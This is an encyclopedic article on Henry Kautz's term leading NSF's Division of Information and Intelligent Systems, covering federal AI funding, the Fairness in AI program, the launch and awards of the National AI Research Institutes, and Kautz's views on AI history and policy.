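# Henry Kautz at the National Science Foundation and the National AI Research Institutes

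## What did Kautz direct at NSF, and what were the federal priorities for AI research?

Henry Kautz (born 1956) is an American computer scientist who headed the Division of Information and Intelligent Systems (IIS) at the National Science Foundation (NSF) from June 2018 until 2022. NSF is the US agency that funds basic research, mostly at universities, and IIS is the main source of its core grants for artificial intelligence. During Kautz's term, NSF launched the National AI Research Institutes, a program of large, multi-year university centers that it announced in October 2019. In the same period, the president issued an order on AI, the government revised its national AI research plan, and NSF nearly doubled the funding it classified as AI.

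Kautz mainly researches logical reasoning and ways to infer what people are doing from sensor data, which have uses in health care. In logical reasoning, he works on practical algorithms for problems that are intractable in the worst case, where the computing time can become impractically long as the problem grows. He earned his doctorate at the University of Rochester in 1987, worked at AT&T Bell Labs and the University of Washington, and returned to Rochester, where he became founding director of its data science institute. *Henry Kautz*, a short biography from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), also lists him as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, from 2010 to 2012.

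Kautz went to NSF as a rotator, a researcher who serves at the agency for a few years before returning to a home institution. A letter from NSF's computing leadership, reproduced in Wright (2018), *NSF/CISE Appoints Dr. Henry Kautz as Division Director*, gave his start date as June 11, 2018. Howard Wactlar had been acting director since February 2017, so IIS had gone sixteen months without a permanent head. According to the University of Rochester's *Henry Kautz to direct intelligent systems division for NSF*, the rotation was for three years, which would have ended in mid-2021.

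He stayed about a year longer. The University of Virginia, where Kautz now teaches, dates his service "2018 to 2022", which fits the reports about his successor, Michael Littman. Brown University's computer science department reported on May 30, 2022 that Littman, a professor there, would take over the division (Brown CS, 2022), and *Man + Machine* describes him arriving at NSF's headquarters in July, at the start of his term (Baek, 2025). Announced terms were evidently approximate, since Brown first gave Littman's as two years and Baek gives it as three.

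### How NSF awards a grant, and what a division director decides

Most NSF research money reaches universities through competitions. The agency publishes a solicitation, a formal call for proposals that sets the topics, amounts, rules and deadlines. Researchers submit proposals, and NSF convenes a panel of outside scientists to advise on their intellectual merit and wider benefit to society. A program officer, the NSF scientist in charge of the program, weighs the panel's reviews against the budget and the mix of projects in the program, then recommends an award or a rejection. The division director approves or refuses the recommendation, and a separate grants office checks the finances and issues any award.

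Kautz had received grants and volunteered on panels for decades, and he told the University of Rochester that the "transparency and fairness" of the process had consistently impressed him.

IIS was one of four units in NSF's directorate for computer and information science and engineering (CISE). The others dealt with the theory of computing and communication, with computer systems and networks, and with shared research infrastructure such as supercomputers. Jim Kurose, who led CISE when Kautz arrived, set out the structure in a talk to Florida's universities. According to Kurose (2018), in *Research Directions*, IIS had three core programs:

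- Cyber-Human Systems, on how people and computers work together.
- Information Integration and Informatics, on managing and analyzing data.
- Robust Intelligence, the program closest to AI in the ordinary sense.

Together they covered machine learning, computer vision, language, robotics, databases, social computing and bioinformatics. IIS, the division Kautz led, spent $195 million in fiscal 2017. Kurose put AI investment across all of CISE at $120 million, so not everything IIS funded was counted as AI.

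Kautz had real but limited powers as division director. According to the University of Rochester, his job was to help create calls for proposals, manage review and award decisions, and work with other NSF officials on strategy and policy. Brown CS's *Michael Littman Has Been Appointed Brown University's Associate Provost For AI* (2024) describes the job similarly under his successor and adds partnerships with other federal agencies. A division director can therefore shape solicitations and turn down a proposal that a panel liked.

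A division director does not control the size of the budget. The president requests an amount, the House and Senate write their own bills, and Congress reconciles them. A division director also does not set priorities alone, and was one of many contributors to a large new initiative in those years. Kurose's diagram of how CISE chose its priorities shows advice coming from the National Academies, computing research associations, a standing advisory committee, and outside reviewers who examine CISE's programs every four years. CISE then settled its program with NSF's leadership, the other directorates, Congress and the White House.

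Kautz had one role beyond NSF, as co-chair of the interagency working group on AI research and development, where federal agencies compare and coordinate their programs. NSF's director, France Córdova, co-chaired the more senior Select Committee on AI, which advises the White House.

### CISE in numbers

Fiscal 2017, which ran from October 2016 to September 2017, was the last full budget year before Kautz arrived. CISE had a research budget of $936 million that year. It received 8,723 proposals, held 390 panels and made 1,819 awards, a success rate of 21 percent. The money supported 17,778 people, including 6,539 graduate students. In *NSF/CISE*, Kurose (2019) told a meeting of computing researchers that CISE had $960 million in fiscal 2018, received 9,151 proposals and made 2,099 awards, with the success rate for research grants still at 21 percent. The rate had risen to 24 percent by fiscal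 2021, according to *NSF FY2022 Request* (2021), a budget analysis by the Computing Research Association.

NSF rejected four computer science proposals for every one it funded, and applicants had few other places to seek money for basic research. According to Kurose's 2019 figures, NSF provided 85 percent of federal support for basic academic research in computer science, compared with 25 percent for science and engineering as a whole. A biologist or physicist whom NSF turns down can more readily try another federal agency. The 85 percent figure covers only basic research, and the Defense Department has long paid for applied AI work at universities. Still, changes in CISE's funding priorities affected most of the academic field.

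### The executive order and the strategic plan

AI was a federal research priority before Kautz took office. The White House's *American AI Initiative One Year Annual Report* (2020) says that in 2017 Donald Trump became the first president to designate it as one. The administration's budget guidance for fiscal 2020 told agencies to invest in fundamental and applied AI research, including machine learning and autonomous systems.

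On February 11, 2019, Trump signed Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order directed agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority in their annual budgets and to report their planned spending on it each year. It also directed agencies to give AI researchers better access to federal data and computing power, to favor AI in fellowships and training programs, and to prepare guidance on regulating AI applications. The order provided no funding, which only Congress can appropriate.

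Weeks after the order made AI a priority, the White House proposed cutting NSF's budget. Its fiscal 2020 request, sent to Congress on March 18, 2019, gave NSF $7.1 billion, down from the $8.075 billion Congress had just enacted for 2019. The request would have cut CISE to 8.1 percent below its 2018 level, but it protected AI while reducing most other computing research. NSF's *Summary Tables* for the year divide its computing research into eleven categories, nine of which shrank. AI grew from $184.5 million to $193.9 million, and large-scale data management was the only other category to grow. Congress did not adopt the cuts. The U.S. government's budget appendix for the next year shows CISE rising from $985 million in 2019 to an estimated $1.016 billion in 2020.

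The scientific agenda came from a second document. In June 2019 the Select Committee on AI issued an update of the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which the Obama administration had first published in 2016. The original had seven strategies. The update kept them and added an eighth:

1. Make long-term investments in AI research.
2. Develop effective methods for people and AI systems to work together.
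3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI.
4. Ensure that AI systems are safe and secure.
5. Develop shared public datasets and environments for training and testing.
6. Measure and evaluate AI through standards and benchmarks.
7. Understand the needs of the national AI research workforce.
8. Expand public-private partnerships (new in 2019).

The plan stayed remarkably consistent across two administrations that had little else in common. Its emphasis on long-term research also suited NSF, because companies have the least reason to fund that kind of work. Kautz was close to the planning as a member of the interagency working group, though the plan was issued in the Select Committee's name.

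NSF's AI goals followed the plan closely. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's fiscal 2021 budget request, lists fundamental research, education and workforce, access to data and computing, and partnerships. Some of the programs under those headings were modest, such as CloudBank, a five-year, $5 million agreement with three universities to help academic computer scientists use commercial cloud services. In another program, NSF partnered with DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to design energy-efficient hardware and methods for machine learning from a continuous stream of data. The largest new item was the AI Institutes.

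### Spending on AI, 2018 to 2021

The total for federal AI spending in these years depends on what counts as AI, and the executive order forced agencies to agree on what to count. The Networking and Information Technology R&D program (NITRD), which coordinates the agencies' computing research, created a budget category called "AI" for work whose main subject is AI. It counted AI-related work in other categories, such as robotics or data analysis, separately. The government-wide count starts with fiscal 2020, and NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* warns that its figures are comparable only with one another.

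The table's 2018 figures come from NSF's budget tables, and its 2019 figures come from later NSF budget tables. The 2020 and 2021 figures for the AI category come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY2022 Budget* (2021). The wider federal totals come from AIwire (2020) for 2020 and from FedScoop's *Biden administration again looks to increase AI R&D funding at civilian agencies* for 2021.

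| Fiscal year | NSF, "AI" category | All nondefense agencies, "AI" category | All nondefense agencies, including AI work in other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $184.5 million | – | – |
| 2019 | $235.0 million | – | – |
| 2020 | $315.4 million | $797.5 million | $1.12 billion |
| 2021 | $357.6 million | $954.9 million | about $1.5 billion |

NSF's figures for 2018 to 2020 are actual spending, while its 2021 figure and both federal figures for 2021 are enacted amounts. In the narrow category, NSF accounted for nearly two-fifths of civilian spending. Military spending is additional, and the Defense Department did not publish a full account of it. Federal Budget IQ (2019), a budget newsletter, cited a speech in which the government's chief technology officer, Michael Kratsios, put military spending at nearly $1 billion.

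By its own broader count, NSF also reported spending $465.2 million on AI in 2019 and, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* chapter in the fiscal 2023 request, $701.8 million in 2021. The 2021 total was well below the $868.1 million the White House had requested for that year.

Little of this growth appeared in the budget of Kautz's own division, IIS. According to NSF's *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*, that budget rose from $195 million in fiscal 2017 to $217.8 million in fiscal 2021, an increase of about 12 percent, and less after inflation. On the broad count, CISE's share of NSF's AI spending fell from 64 percent in 2019 to 49 percent in 2021. Part of that fall reflects a change in accounting, because the later table assigns $86.8 million to a technology directorate that NSF set up only in 2022. But AI spending in mathematics and the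 physical sciences also rose from $23.5 million to $110.6 million over the same two years. As AI funding spread across the foundation, Kautz increasingly had to work through programs that he shared with other directorates. Some of the rise may also be relabeling, because researchers and program officers had reason to describe borderline work as AI once the White House had declared AI a priority.

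### The Fairness in AI program and Amazon's money

When Rochester announced his appointment, Kautz said that AI "can also be used for unethical purposes" and that he hoped to steer research toward its benefits. An early program from his division addressed part of that concern and drew NSF into a public argument over who should fund such work.

In 2019 NSF and Amazon agreed to each put up to $10 million over three years into university research on fairness in AI. IIS and NSF's division for behavioral and cognitive sciences jointly issued the solicitation for research on how to detect and reduce bias in AI systems, explain and validate their decisions, and hold someone accountable for them. Letters of intent were due on May 10, 2019 and full proposals on June 25. Kurose spoke for the program when NSF announced it, and ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*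 quotes him on the need for trustworthy systems.

Critics quickly objected to Amazon's involvement, because the company sold AI services, including to the federal government, and had an obvious interest in what researchers would come to regard as fair. AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) reported critics' warnings that large AI companies were trying to tilt the fairness debate their way, and noted that the program's title included Amazon's name. Sarah T. Roberts, who studies information at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote on Twitter that she would love a share of the funding but wondered about "foxes guarding the hen house". Government Technology, which quoted her, also reported a more practical worry that scholars who refuse Amazon's money to avoid a conflict of interest might not apply, and would lose access to a federal program in their own field.

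NSF responded that the program's terms gave Amazon no role in selecting proposals, so the usual panels and program officers chose them. It also argued that company involvement improved the research. In *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*, the agency wrote that firms could apply results quickly when the research questions drew on real data and systems, and that no sector could settle the hardest questions about fairness alone.

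The first part addresses the crudest fear, that Amazon would pick friendly researchers. It doesn't address the concerns of the scholars who stayed away, or whether a sponsor influences a field simply by choosing which topic to co-fund. Amazon's share was about $3.3 million a year, roughly one percent of what NSF spent in its AI category in 2020. But it was half of this program's money, and federal policy was encouraging more such arrangements.

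NSF continued the partnership, revising the solicitation in 2020 and again in 2021, when it set project budgets at $600,000 to $1 million. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* explains that the amounts listed for the resulting grants leave out Amazon's contribution.

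## How were the National AI Research Institutes designed and launched?

NSF created the AI Institutes for research that needs more people and time than smaller grants can support. A grant from the Fairness in AI program, for example, is at most $1 million, which can pay for a few professors and their students. NSF opened the institutes program on October 8, 2019, offering up to $20 million per institute over as long as five years. By the summer of 2021, NSF and its partners had funded 18 institutes.

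### The case for larger centers

Researchers who would later compete for such centers made the fullest argument for them. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) found that most academic AI projects were short and narrow, with a single principal investigator and enough money to support two or three faculty members. Companies had built up datasets, computing power and engineering staffs that universities could not match. For example, Google's knowledge graph, a large database of facts about people, places and products, reportedly held 70 billion facts about a billion entities. Outside researchers had little or no access to it and no means of building their own. Professors were also leaving for industry to use such resources.

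Yolanda Gil, of the University of Southern California, was then president of AAAI, and Bart Selman, of Cornell, was president-elect. AAAI sponsored their roadmap with the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), a body within the Computing Research Association (CRA) that helps the field plan its research. According to CRA's *Visioning Activity*, the organizers held three workshops in the fall and winter of 2018–2019 and a town hall at AAAI's annual meeting.

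Gil and Selman proposed a set of National AI Research Centers. Each would join several universities around one broad topic and receive about $100 million a year for at least ten years, enough to support roughly 100 faculty members, 50 visiting fellows, 200 engineers and 500 students. They also wanted "mission-driven" laboratories, such as hospitals and schools equipped for AI experiments, at a similar annual cost. Their condition was that the new money not come out of existing programs for ordinary grants.

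NSF's institutes were much smaller than the centers Gil and Selman proposed in the roadmap. Each institute would get about $4 million a year, compared with about $100 million for a center, and for half as long. All 18 institutes funded by 2021 would together receive about $72 million a year, less than a single center. Like the centers, each institute would bring together several universities to work on one subject and train students.

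### Where NSF got the idea

It is hard to determine how much the roadmap influenced NSF's program. The Computing Community Consortium (2020) called the program an early effect of the roadmap and said that NSF's solicitation had cited the roadmap. In the solicitation's synopsis, however, NSF mentioned only "visioning activities in the scientific community", which it said had informed the 2019 strategic plan.

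The dates also complicate the CCC's account. Donlon and Hwa's (2019) slides for applicants, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, list a meeting of potential partners on May 29, 2019, more than two months before Gil and Selman published the roadmap. Participants there discussed teams from many institutions, longer funding and "living labs". But the roadmap's workshops were over by then, so its ideas may well have reached NSF before the document did.

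NSF was involved in the roadmap from the start. It supported the work through two grants, and CRA's *NextGen AI* reported in 2018 that Kautz was helping to coordinate the effort with the CCC. The roadmap is good evidence that prominent academics wanted national centers, but NSF's involvement makes it weaker evidence that they came to the idea independently of the agency that would fund the centers.

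NSF also had its own models for the institutes. In an email announcing the solicitation to researchers in his division's field, Kautz compared the institutes to NSF's Engineering Research Centers and said they were twice the size of Expeditions, CISE's awards for large teams. UCD4IDS's *Call for Proposals on the National AI Research Institutes*, a page on a University of California, Davis site, reproduces his email and one from Erwin Gianchandani, then acting head of CISE. Gianchandani named the executive order and the strategic plan first, then the community's visioning effort.

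### The first solicitation, NSF 20-503

NSF's solicitation *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (NSF 20-503, 2019) set out a joint program with the Department of Agriculture's National Institute of Food and Agriculture (USDA-NIFA), the research arm of the Department of Homeland Security, the Federal Highway Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Applicants could choose between two tracks.

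The planning track offered up to $500,000 over at most two years to teams that were not yet ready to run an institute. They could spend it on workshops, partnerships and exploratory research in any area of AI that suited NSF or its partners. The institute track offered $16 million to $20 million over four to five years, and proposals had to focus on at least one of six themes that NSF had picked for that year. Institute proposals were due on January 28, 2020, which gave teams sixteen weeks.

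NSF expected to make about eight planning grants and between one and six institute awards, and gave its budget as $24 million to $124 million. The range follows from the maximum award sizes:

- Eight planning grants at $500,000 come to $4 million.
- With one institute at $20 million, the total is $24 million.
- With six institutes at $20 million each, the total is $124 million.

The wide range suggests that NSF did not want to promise much before seeing the proposals. It did plan to continue, since Gianchandani's email said he anticipated about $200 million over six years.

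The six themes were:

- Trustworthy AI.
- Foundations of Machine Learning, on why learning methods work and when they fail.
- AI-Driven Innovation in Agriculture and the Food System.
- AI-Augmented Learning, on education from preschool to job training.
- AI for Accelerating Molecular Synthesis and Manufacturing, on finding new molecules and cleaner ways to make them.
- AI for Discovery in Physics.

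Donlon and Hwa explained that NSF had judged each of the six themes by whether enough researchers were ready to respond and whether a partner had committed money. An important problem without a sponsor would therefore have had to wait. Agriculture qualified on funding because USDA-NIFA would pay, and applicants in that theme had to name it as their funder.

### What every institute had to do

Every institute had five duties, whatever its theme. It had to advance foundational research, meaning AI theory and methods not tied to one field of application. It also had to do use-inspired research, which is basic research within a real application, meant to produce both new AI knowledge and a solution. Finally, it had to train students and workers, bring several disciplines together, and serve as a meeting point for universities, companies and government.

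NSF used recurrent neural networks to illustrate the link between foundational and use-inspired research. Researchers working where machine learning meets linguistics developed these networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The networks greatly improved software for speech and text, and they also contributed to AI in general. NSF wanted institutes to repeat that pattern, and it explicitly ruled out work that merely applied known techniques to a new subject.

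Some scientists in the application fields thought this asked too much. When NSF announced the program, Kristofer Reyes, who works on materials design at the University at Buffalo, welcomed the longer funding but complained that earlier calls for interdisciplinary proposals had demanded novelty in both the AI and the materials science. He argued that applying AI to materials was research in its own right. His objection has some force. A chemist may gain more from a well-understood algorithm than from a new one, but an institute that must produce new AI has a reason to choose the new one. However, NSF already had programs for chemistry and physics, and it had set this one up to advance AI.

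NSF required each team to submit one proposal through a lead organization, which would pass money on to the others. It barred universities from offering to add their own funds, so richer ones could not improve their chances that way. The awards were cooperative agreements, under which NSF reviews progress every year, sometimes with a site visit, and can withhold the next year's money. Each institute also needed a manager, an outside advisory board and a plan for training its staff in research ethics.

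### What the call said about safety

NSF's definition of AI research covers work on the benefits and risks of AI systems, and lists explainable and trustworthy AI, validation, safety, security and privacy among the relevant areas. This made safety research eligible for funding under the program but did not require any institute to do it.

The Trustworthy AI theme went further, because it reserved a place in the competition for the subject. It named four things that people should be able to trust an AI system to do:

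- Work reliably, including under attack. NSF wanted more than good scores on a set of test problems, and suggested formal guarantees of worst-case performance for critical uses.
- Explain its conclusions in terms that its users understand, with an indication of how confident it is.
- Protect the personal information of the people whose data trained it.
- Avoid socially harmful bias, whether from unrepresentative data or from mistaken assumptions in the design.

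NSF also told applicants in this theme to study governance and ethics alongside the technology, reasoning that trustworthy AI would need policies as well as technical advances. The theme covered planning, automated reasoning and robots as well as machine learning. It dealt with faults in systems that people were already using or would soon use. In its introduction, NSF listed "control" among the aspects of AI that needed more study, but the theme contains no question about systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend.

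In the machine-learning theme, NSF asked whether a "neuro-symbolic" method could combine the advantages of two approaches to AI, a question close to Kautz's own interests. Older AI systems stored knowledge as symbols that a program could reason about, while deep learning represents concepts as lists of numbers that it learns from data. NSF also asked how a system can learn causes rather than correlations, and how to give it knowledge in advance so that it doesn't have to rediscover Newton's laws from large amounts of data.

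### The first seven institutes

NSF (2020) announced the first awards on August 26, 2020. All six themes produced at least one institute, and agriculture produced two.

| Institute | Lead university | Theme | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on Trustworthy AI in Weather, Climate, and Coastal Oceanography | Oklahoma | Trustworthy AI | NSF |
| Foundations of Machine Learning | Texas at Austin | Foundations of Machine Learning | NSF |
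| Student-AI Teaming | Colorado Boulder | AI-Augmented Learning | NSF |
| Molecular Discovery, Synthetic Strategy, and Manufacturing | Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Molecular synthesis | NSF |
| Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Physics | NSF |
| Next Generation Food Systems | California, Davis | Agriculture | USDA-NIFA |
| Future Agricultural Resilience, Management, and Sustainability | Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Agriculture | USDA-NIFA |

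Each institute received about $20 million over five years, for a total of $100 million from NSF and $40 million from USDA-NIFA. NSF also named Homeland Security and the Federal Highway Administration as partners but did not say which institutes they supported. Veterans Affairs was no longer listed.

The University of Oklahoma's institute won the Trustworthy AI theme with a proposal about weather. It brings together specialists in AI, atmospheric and ocean science, and risk communication. In the NSF article *New NSF AI Research Institutes to push forward the frontiers*, Gibson describes its basic research as an effort to understand how algorithms turn huge, varied datasets into predictions of events such as hurricanes and tornadoes. With that understanding, scientists could tell the public how much to rely on a forecast.

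Weather forecasting is a sensible subject for studying trust because forecasters soon find out whether a prediction was right, and people may die if it was wrong. The choice also narrowed the theme, because forecasting raises hard questions about reliability and explanation but fewer about privacy or social bias, which made up half of NSF's list.

The Texas institute studied the theory of deep learning, including why its algorithms find good solutions when conventional statistics suggests they should not. At Colorado, researchers planned "AI partners" that would follow classroom discussions through speech, gesture and facial expression, and detect which students the others were leaving out. The chemistry institute at Illinois wanted software that would let people without a doctorate in synthetic chemistry design and make molecules. The MIT group aimed to build physical laws into AI methods,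 partly to help select data for analysis in experiments such as the Large Hadron Collider. Of the two agricultural institutes, Davis covered the food system from plant breeding to nutrition, and Illinois worked on farm labor, livestock and soil.

NSF called the awards the country's "most significant federal investment in AI research and workforce development to date". They totaled $140 million over five years, or $28 million a year, less than a tenth of what NSF alone spent in its AI category in 2020. Each award was unusually large, but most of NSF's AI money still went elsewhere. Gianchandani modestly described the awards to HPCwire (2020) as "a first installment".

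### NSF 20-604 and the 2021 awards

NSF published the second solicitation on the day it announced the first winners. *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2020), numbered NSF 20-604, offered $128 million to $160 million for about eight institutes, again the number of awards multiplied by the minimum and maximum award sizes. It kept the themes on learning and agriculture, asked for an additional institute on adult learning, and added six themes: human-AI interaction, optimization, advanced computing infrastructure for science, computer and network systems, dynamic systems, and biology.

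NSF offered no planning grants this time. Kautz's launch email had said that themes for 2021 and later would draw partly on ideas from the planning grants. But NSF chose the new themes within seven months of the deadline for planning proposals, too soon for two-year projects to have produced much.

The new rules also allowed each organization to lead at most two proposals, where the first call had set no limit. NSF wrote that it wanted lead institutions "distributed throughout the country". The rules made working across several organizations a separate duty, which raised the number of duties from five to six.

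The most consequential change was the addition of corporate sponsors, namely Accenture, Amazon, Google and Intel. Amazon and Google each helped fund the human-AI interaction theme, and Intel helped fund the theme on optimization, the search for the best solution among a vast number of possibilities. For the optimization theme, NSF asked that some of the work involve the automated design or management of computer systems, software or hardware, and gave chip design as an example. Intel makes chips, and this overlap shows why Amazon's part in the Fairness in AI program had drawn critics. It does not prove that Intel dictated the text, because chip design is a classic optimization problem that academics would study anyway.

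NSF dropped trustworthy AI as a separate theme and wrote some of its concerns into the others. It asked applicants in human-AI interaction to develop ways for a system to learn people's goals and preferences while working with them, and to consider principles including "lack of deception." These requirements bear more directly on whether an AI system does what people intend than anything in the 2019 theme. In the dynamic systems theme, on controlling things such as power grids and vehicles, NSF asked for safety and reliability even when data are scarce and decisions must be immediate.

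In July 2021, NSF and its partners announced another 11 institutes, three more than the solicitation had anticipated, for a combined $220 million. NSF's *Expanding the geography of innovation* (2021) lists seven research areas for them, not including biology. The institutes' names below come from *NSF's National AI Institutes* (2024), an issue of AI Magazine in which the first 18 institutes described their work.

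| Research area | Institutes funded in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Human-AI interaction | AI-CARING (assistance for people and their caregivers) |
| Optimization | AI4OPT; TILOS (chip design, networks and robotics) |
| Advanced computing infrastructure | ICICLE (making AI easier to use) |
| Computer and network systems | Athena; AI-EDGE (both on computing near the user, rather than in distant data centers) |
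| Dynamic systems | Dynamics AI (scientific discovery, engineering design and control) |
| Learning | EngageAI; AI-ALOE (retraining adults) |
| Agriculture | AIIRA (resilient crops and farms); AgAID (farm labor and decisions) |

The two rounds totaled $360 million, well above the $200 million that Gianchandani had anticipated over six years. According to NSF, the institutes and their partner organizations reached 40 states and the District of Columbia, up from about 20 states in the first round.

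### Kautz's part in the program

The biography of Kautz that JST published while he was at NSF states that he "leads the National AI Research Institutes program", and the University of Virginia's biography uses the same words in the past tense. People usually supply or at least approve such biographies, so these are little more than Kautz's own description of his job.

The program's organization partly supports that description. James Donlon and Rebecca Hwa, who presented the first solicitation to applicants in November 2019, both worked in IIS. For the second solicitation, NSF listed at least one IIS program officer under each of the eight themes. Kautz's division was clearly central to the work, and he had helped with the roadmap, so he was involved in planning for AI research more than a year before the launch.

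Many others also shaped the program. Donlon and Hwa's slides list 31 NSF contacts, only five of them from IIS. The rest worked in other parts of CISE, in the directorates for biology, education, engineering, the geosciences, mathematics and physical sciences, and the social sciences, and in an agency-wide office. The partner agencies had their own representatives. Gianchandani announced the program to the computing field, and he and Donlon spoke to HPCwire on its behalf when the first awards were announced. AI Magazine later identified Donlon, not Kautz's successor, as the program's director.

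NSF published the solicitations without naming individual authors, so it is also unclear which parts Kautz wrote, if any. The neuro-symbolic question in the first call and the optimization theme in the second are close to his research on reasoning and intractable problems, but many other AI researchers shared those interests. In his launch email, Kautz wrote as "we" throughout and thanked colleagues across government and the scientific community for helping to "shape and realize this vision".

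## What did Kautz say government should do about AI?

Kautz thought federal research funding was essential to American science, and he objected to several proposed laws to restrain AI. He set out his views most fully in the Robert S. Engelmore Memorial Lecture, which he gave at AAAI's annual meeting in New York on February 10, 2020, while he was running IIS. He finished a written version in August 2021, and AI Magazine published it in 2022. In it, he stated that the opinions were not NSF's.

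Kautz (2021) made many of the same arguments under his NSF title in *The Third AI Summer*, a set of slides for a summer school in Taipei. Given the disclaimer in the article, it is fairest to read the slides as his own views too, rather than as agency policy.

He had sounded more hopeful before he took the job. In 2018 he told the University of Rochester that most of the changes brought by AI and data science were "for the good". He also called NSF "a true force for good in the nation and the world", and said the US would not lead in science without it. Less than two years later, in the abstract of his Engelmore Lecture, *The Third AI Summer* (Kautz, 2020), he warned that people were already using AI "to eliminate human freedom and dignity". He did not think a dystopia was inevitable, and wrote that AI might instead bring unprecedented prosperity, knowledge and freedom.

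Kautz seems to have said little in public about AI policy since he left NSF. *Talks*, his own list at the University of Virginia, has six entries from 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as public health, heritage science and combining logic with neural networks. None of the titles is about government, but the list omits the Taipei talk, so it may omit others.

### Why he expected no third AI winter

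An AI winter is a period in which funding and commercial interest fall sharply after unmet promises, and an AI summer is the opposite. Kautz divided the history of the field into three summers and two winters:

| Period | Kautz's dates | What he associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| First summer | 1948–1966 | Early neural networks, logic and search |
| First winter | 1967–1977 | Cuts at DARPA; the Lighthill report in Britain |
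| Second summer | 1978–1987 | Expert systems, programs that encode specialists' knowledge |
| Second winter | 1988–2011 | Expert systems that cost too much to maintain; a collapse in sales of AI workstations; the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project |
| Third summer | 2012– | Deep learning |

In Kautz's account, AI researchers promised government funders too much and lost funding when they failed to deliver. DARPA had paid for speech recognition and an autonomous tank, and neither worked in practice. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 that AI programs succeeded only in toy "micro-worlds". He thought they would never cope with the real world, where the number of possibilities a program must search grows explosively. In his slides, Kautz described the result as the "complete dismantling" of British AI research.

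But Kautz said research continued through both AI winters, and the dates in the slides support this. Paul Werbos described backpropagation, now the standard way to train neural networks with many layers, in 1974. MYCIN, a medical expert system that helped start the second summer, dates from the mid-1970s. In 1992 and 1993, early in the second winter, Kautz did some of his best-known work with Bart Selman, on turning planning problems into logic puzzles that a computer can solve quickly.

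Those dates also support long-term funding, though Kautz did not make that argument in the slides. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the artificial neuron in 1943, and deep learning took off in 2012. Few companies would wait that long for a return. In the article, Kautz noted that federal funding for fundamental AI research had been flat for most of 20 years, although NSF's AI spending was rising quickly by the time he wrote.

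Kautz thought a third AI winter unlikely because AI had become useful. His example in Taipei was GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. It continued an opening about unicorns in the Andes as a coherent news story. Kautz found it "truly unreasonable" that "statistical monkeys at typewriters" could write like this. He stressed that such systems were nothing like human minds, and that even an octopus's brain was more like ours. But they worked well enough to run powerful applications, and customers pay for those whether or not the software thinks like a person.

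This is a good reason to expect companies to keep investing, but a weaker reason to expect governments to keep paying for basic research at universities. Kautz himself said this government funding stayed flat for years, and a legislator who sees companies spending heavily on AI may conclude that public money is unnecessary.

### Was there a first winter?

Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, disputes the first part of this history in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. He accepts that people lost faith in AI and its funding fell from the late 1980s, but he found that the field grew during the 1970s.

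His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, or one in every eleven ACM members. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977, and in 1979 American researchers founded the society that Kautz later led.

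Kautz wrote that Parliament commissioned the Lighthill report. According to Haigh, Britain's Science Research Council commissioned it, specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Lighthill supported work on industrial automation and on the workings of the brain but opposed the attempt to combine them into a general science of machine intelligence, which makes it hard to read the report as a rejection of all AI research. Haigh doubts that an attack on one controversial laboratory caused a funding collapse in other countries.

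The disagreement about DARPA matters more for Kautz's argument. Haigh attributes the change there largely to Congress, which worried during the Vietnam War that the military had too much influence over universities and barred the agency from funding research without a direct military use. Haigh dates the law to 1973, while Kautz's slides cite the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, but they describe the same shift in policy. Because it applied to every field DARPA supported, AI researchers could have lost money even if they had promised far less.

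Membership figures measure interest in a field, not its funding. Haigh concedes that the few elite laboratories that depended on large DARPA contracts may well have suffered, and suggests that their researchers, who later wrote the memoirs and gave the keynotes, shaped how everyone else remembered the decade. Haigh's evidence is therefore compatible with Kautz's claim that research continued regardless, but not with his claim about a general winter.

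There is still good evidence that overpromising was common and sometimes harmful. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that within 25 years machines would be able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations". Inflated hopes hurt machine translation most directly. A panel sponsored by the Defense Department, NSF and the CIA published a damning review of the field in 1966, and American funding for it fell sharply.

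Haigh's explanation of why early AI was so vulnerable also supports Kautz's forecast. The work was concentrated in a few laboratories, needed expensive computers, and produced almost nothing a company could sell. The last condition plainly no longer holds. But university researchers still depend heavily on NSF, and a change of mood in Congress could hurt them again even while commercial AI prospered.

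### Rivalry with China

Kautz asked in his Taipei slides whether "AI supremacy" amounted to "world supremacy", and left the question open. He also used the phrase "China's Sputnik Moment", which usually refers to when AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat top human players in 2016 and 2017. Many observers believe these victories persuaded China's leaders to invest heavily in AI, much as the Soviet satellite had alarmed Americans in 1957.

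In the article he hoped that competition between the two countries would resemble the space race rather than the nuclear arms race. A space race rewards scientific achievement, and one country's discoveries can benefit the other, while an arms race mostly leaves both sides in greater danger. The comparison has obvious appeal, especially for someone at NSF, whose budget Congress greatly increased after Sputnik.

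Kautz's hope depends on a sharper contrast between the space race and the arms race than history supports. The rockets that launched the first satellites came from missile programs, and the American and Soviet governments valued them for that reason. AI presents the same problem, because a method for recognizing objects in photographs can also help guide a weapon. A government that funds AI research openly and generously may therefore get both kinds of race, and Kautz's comparison doesn't show how to choose between them.

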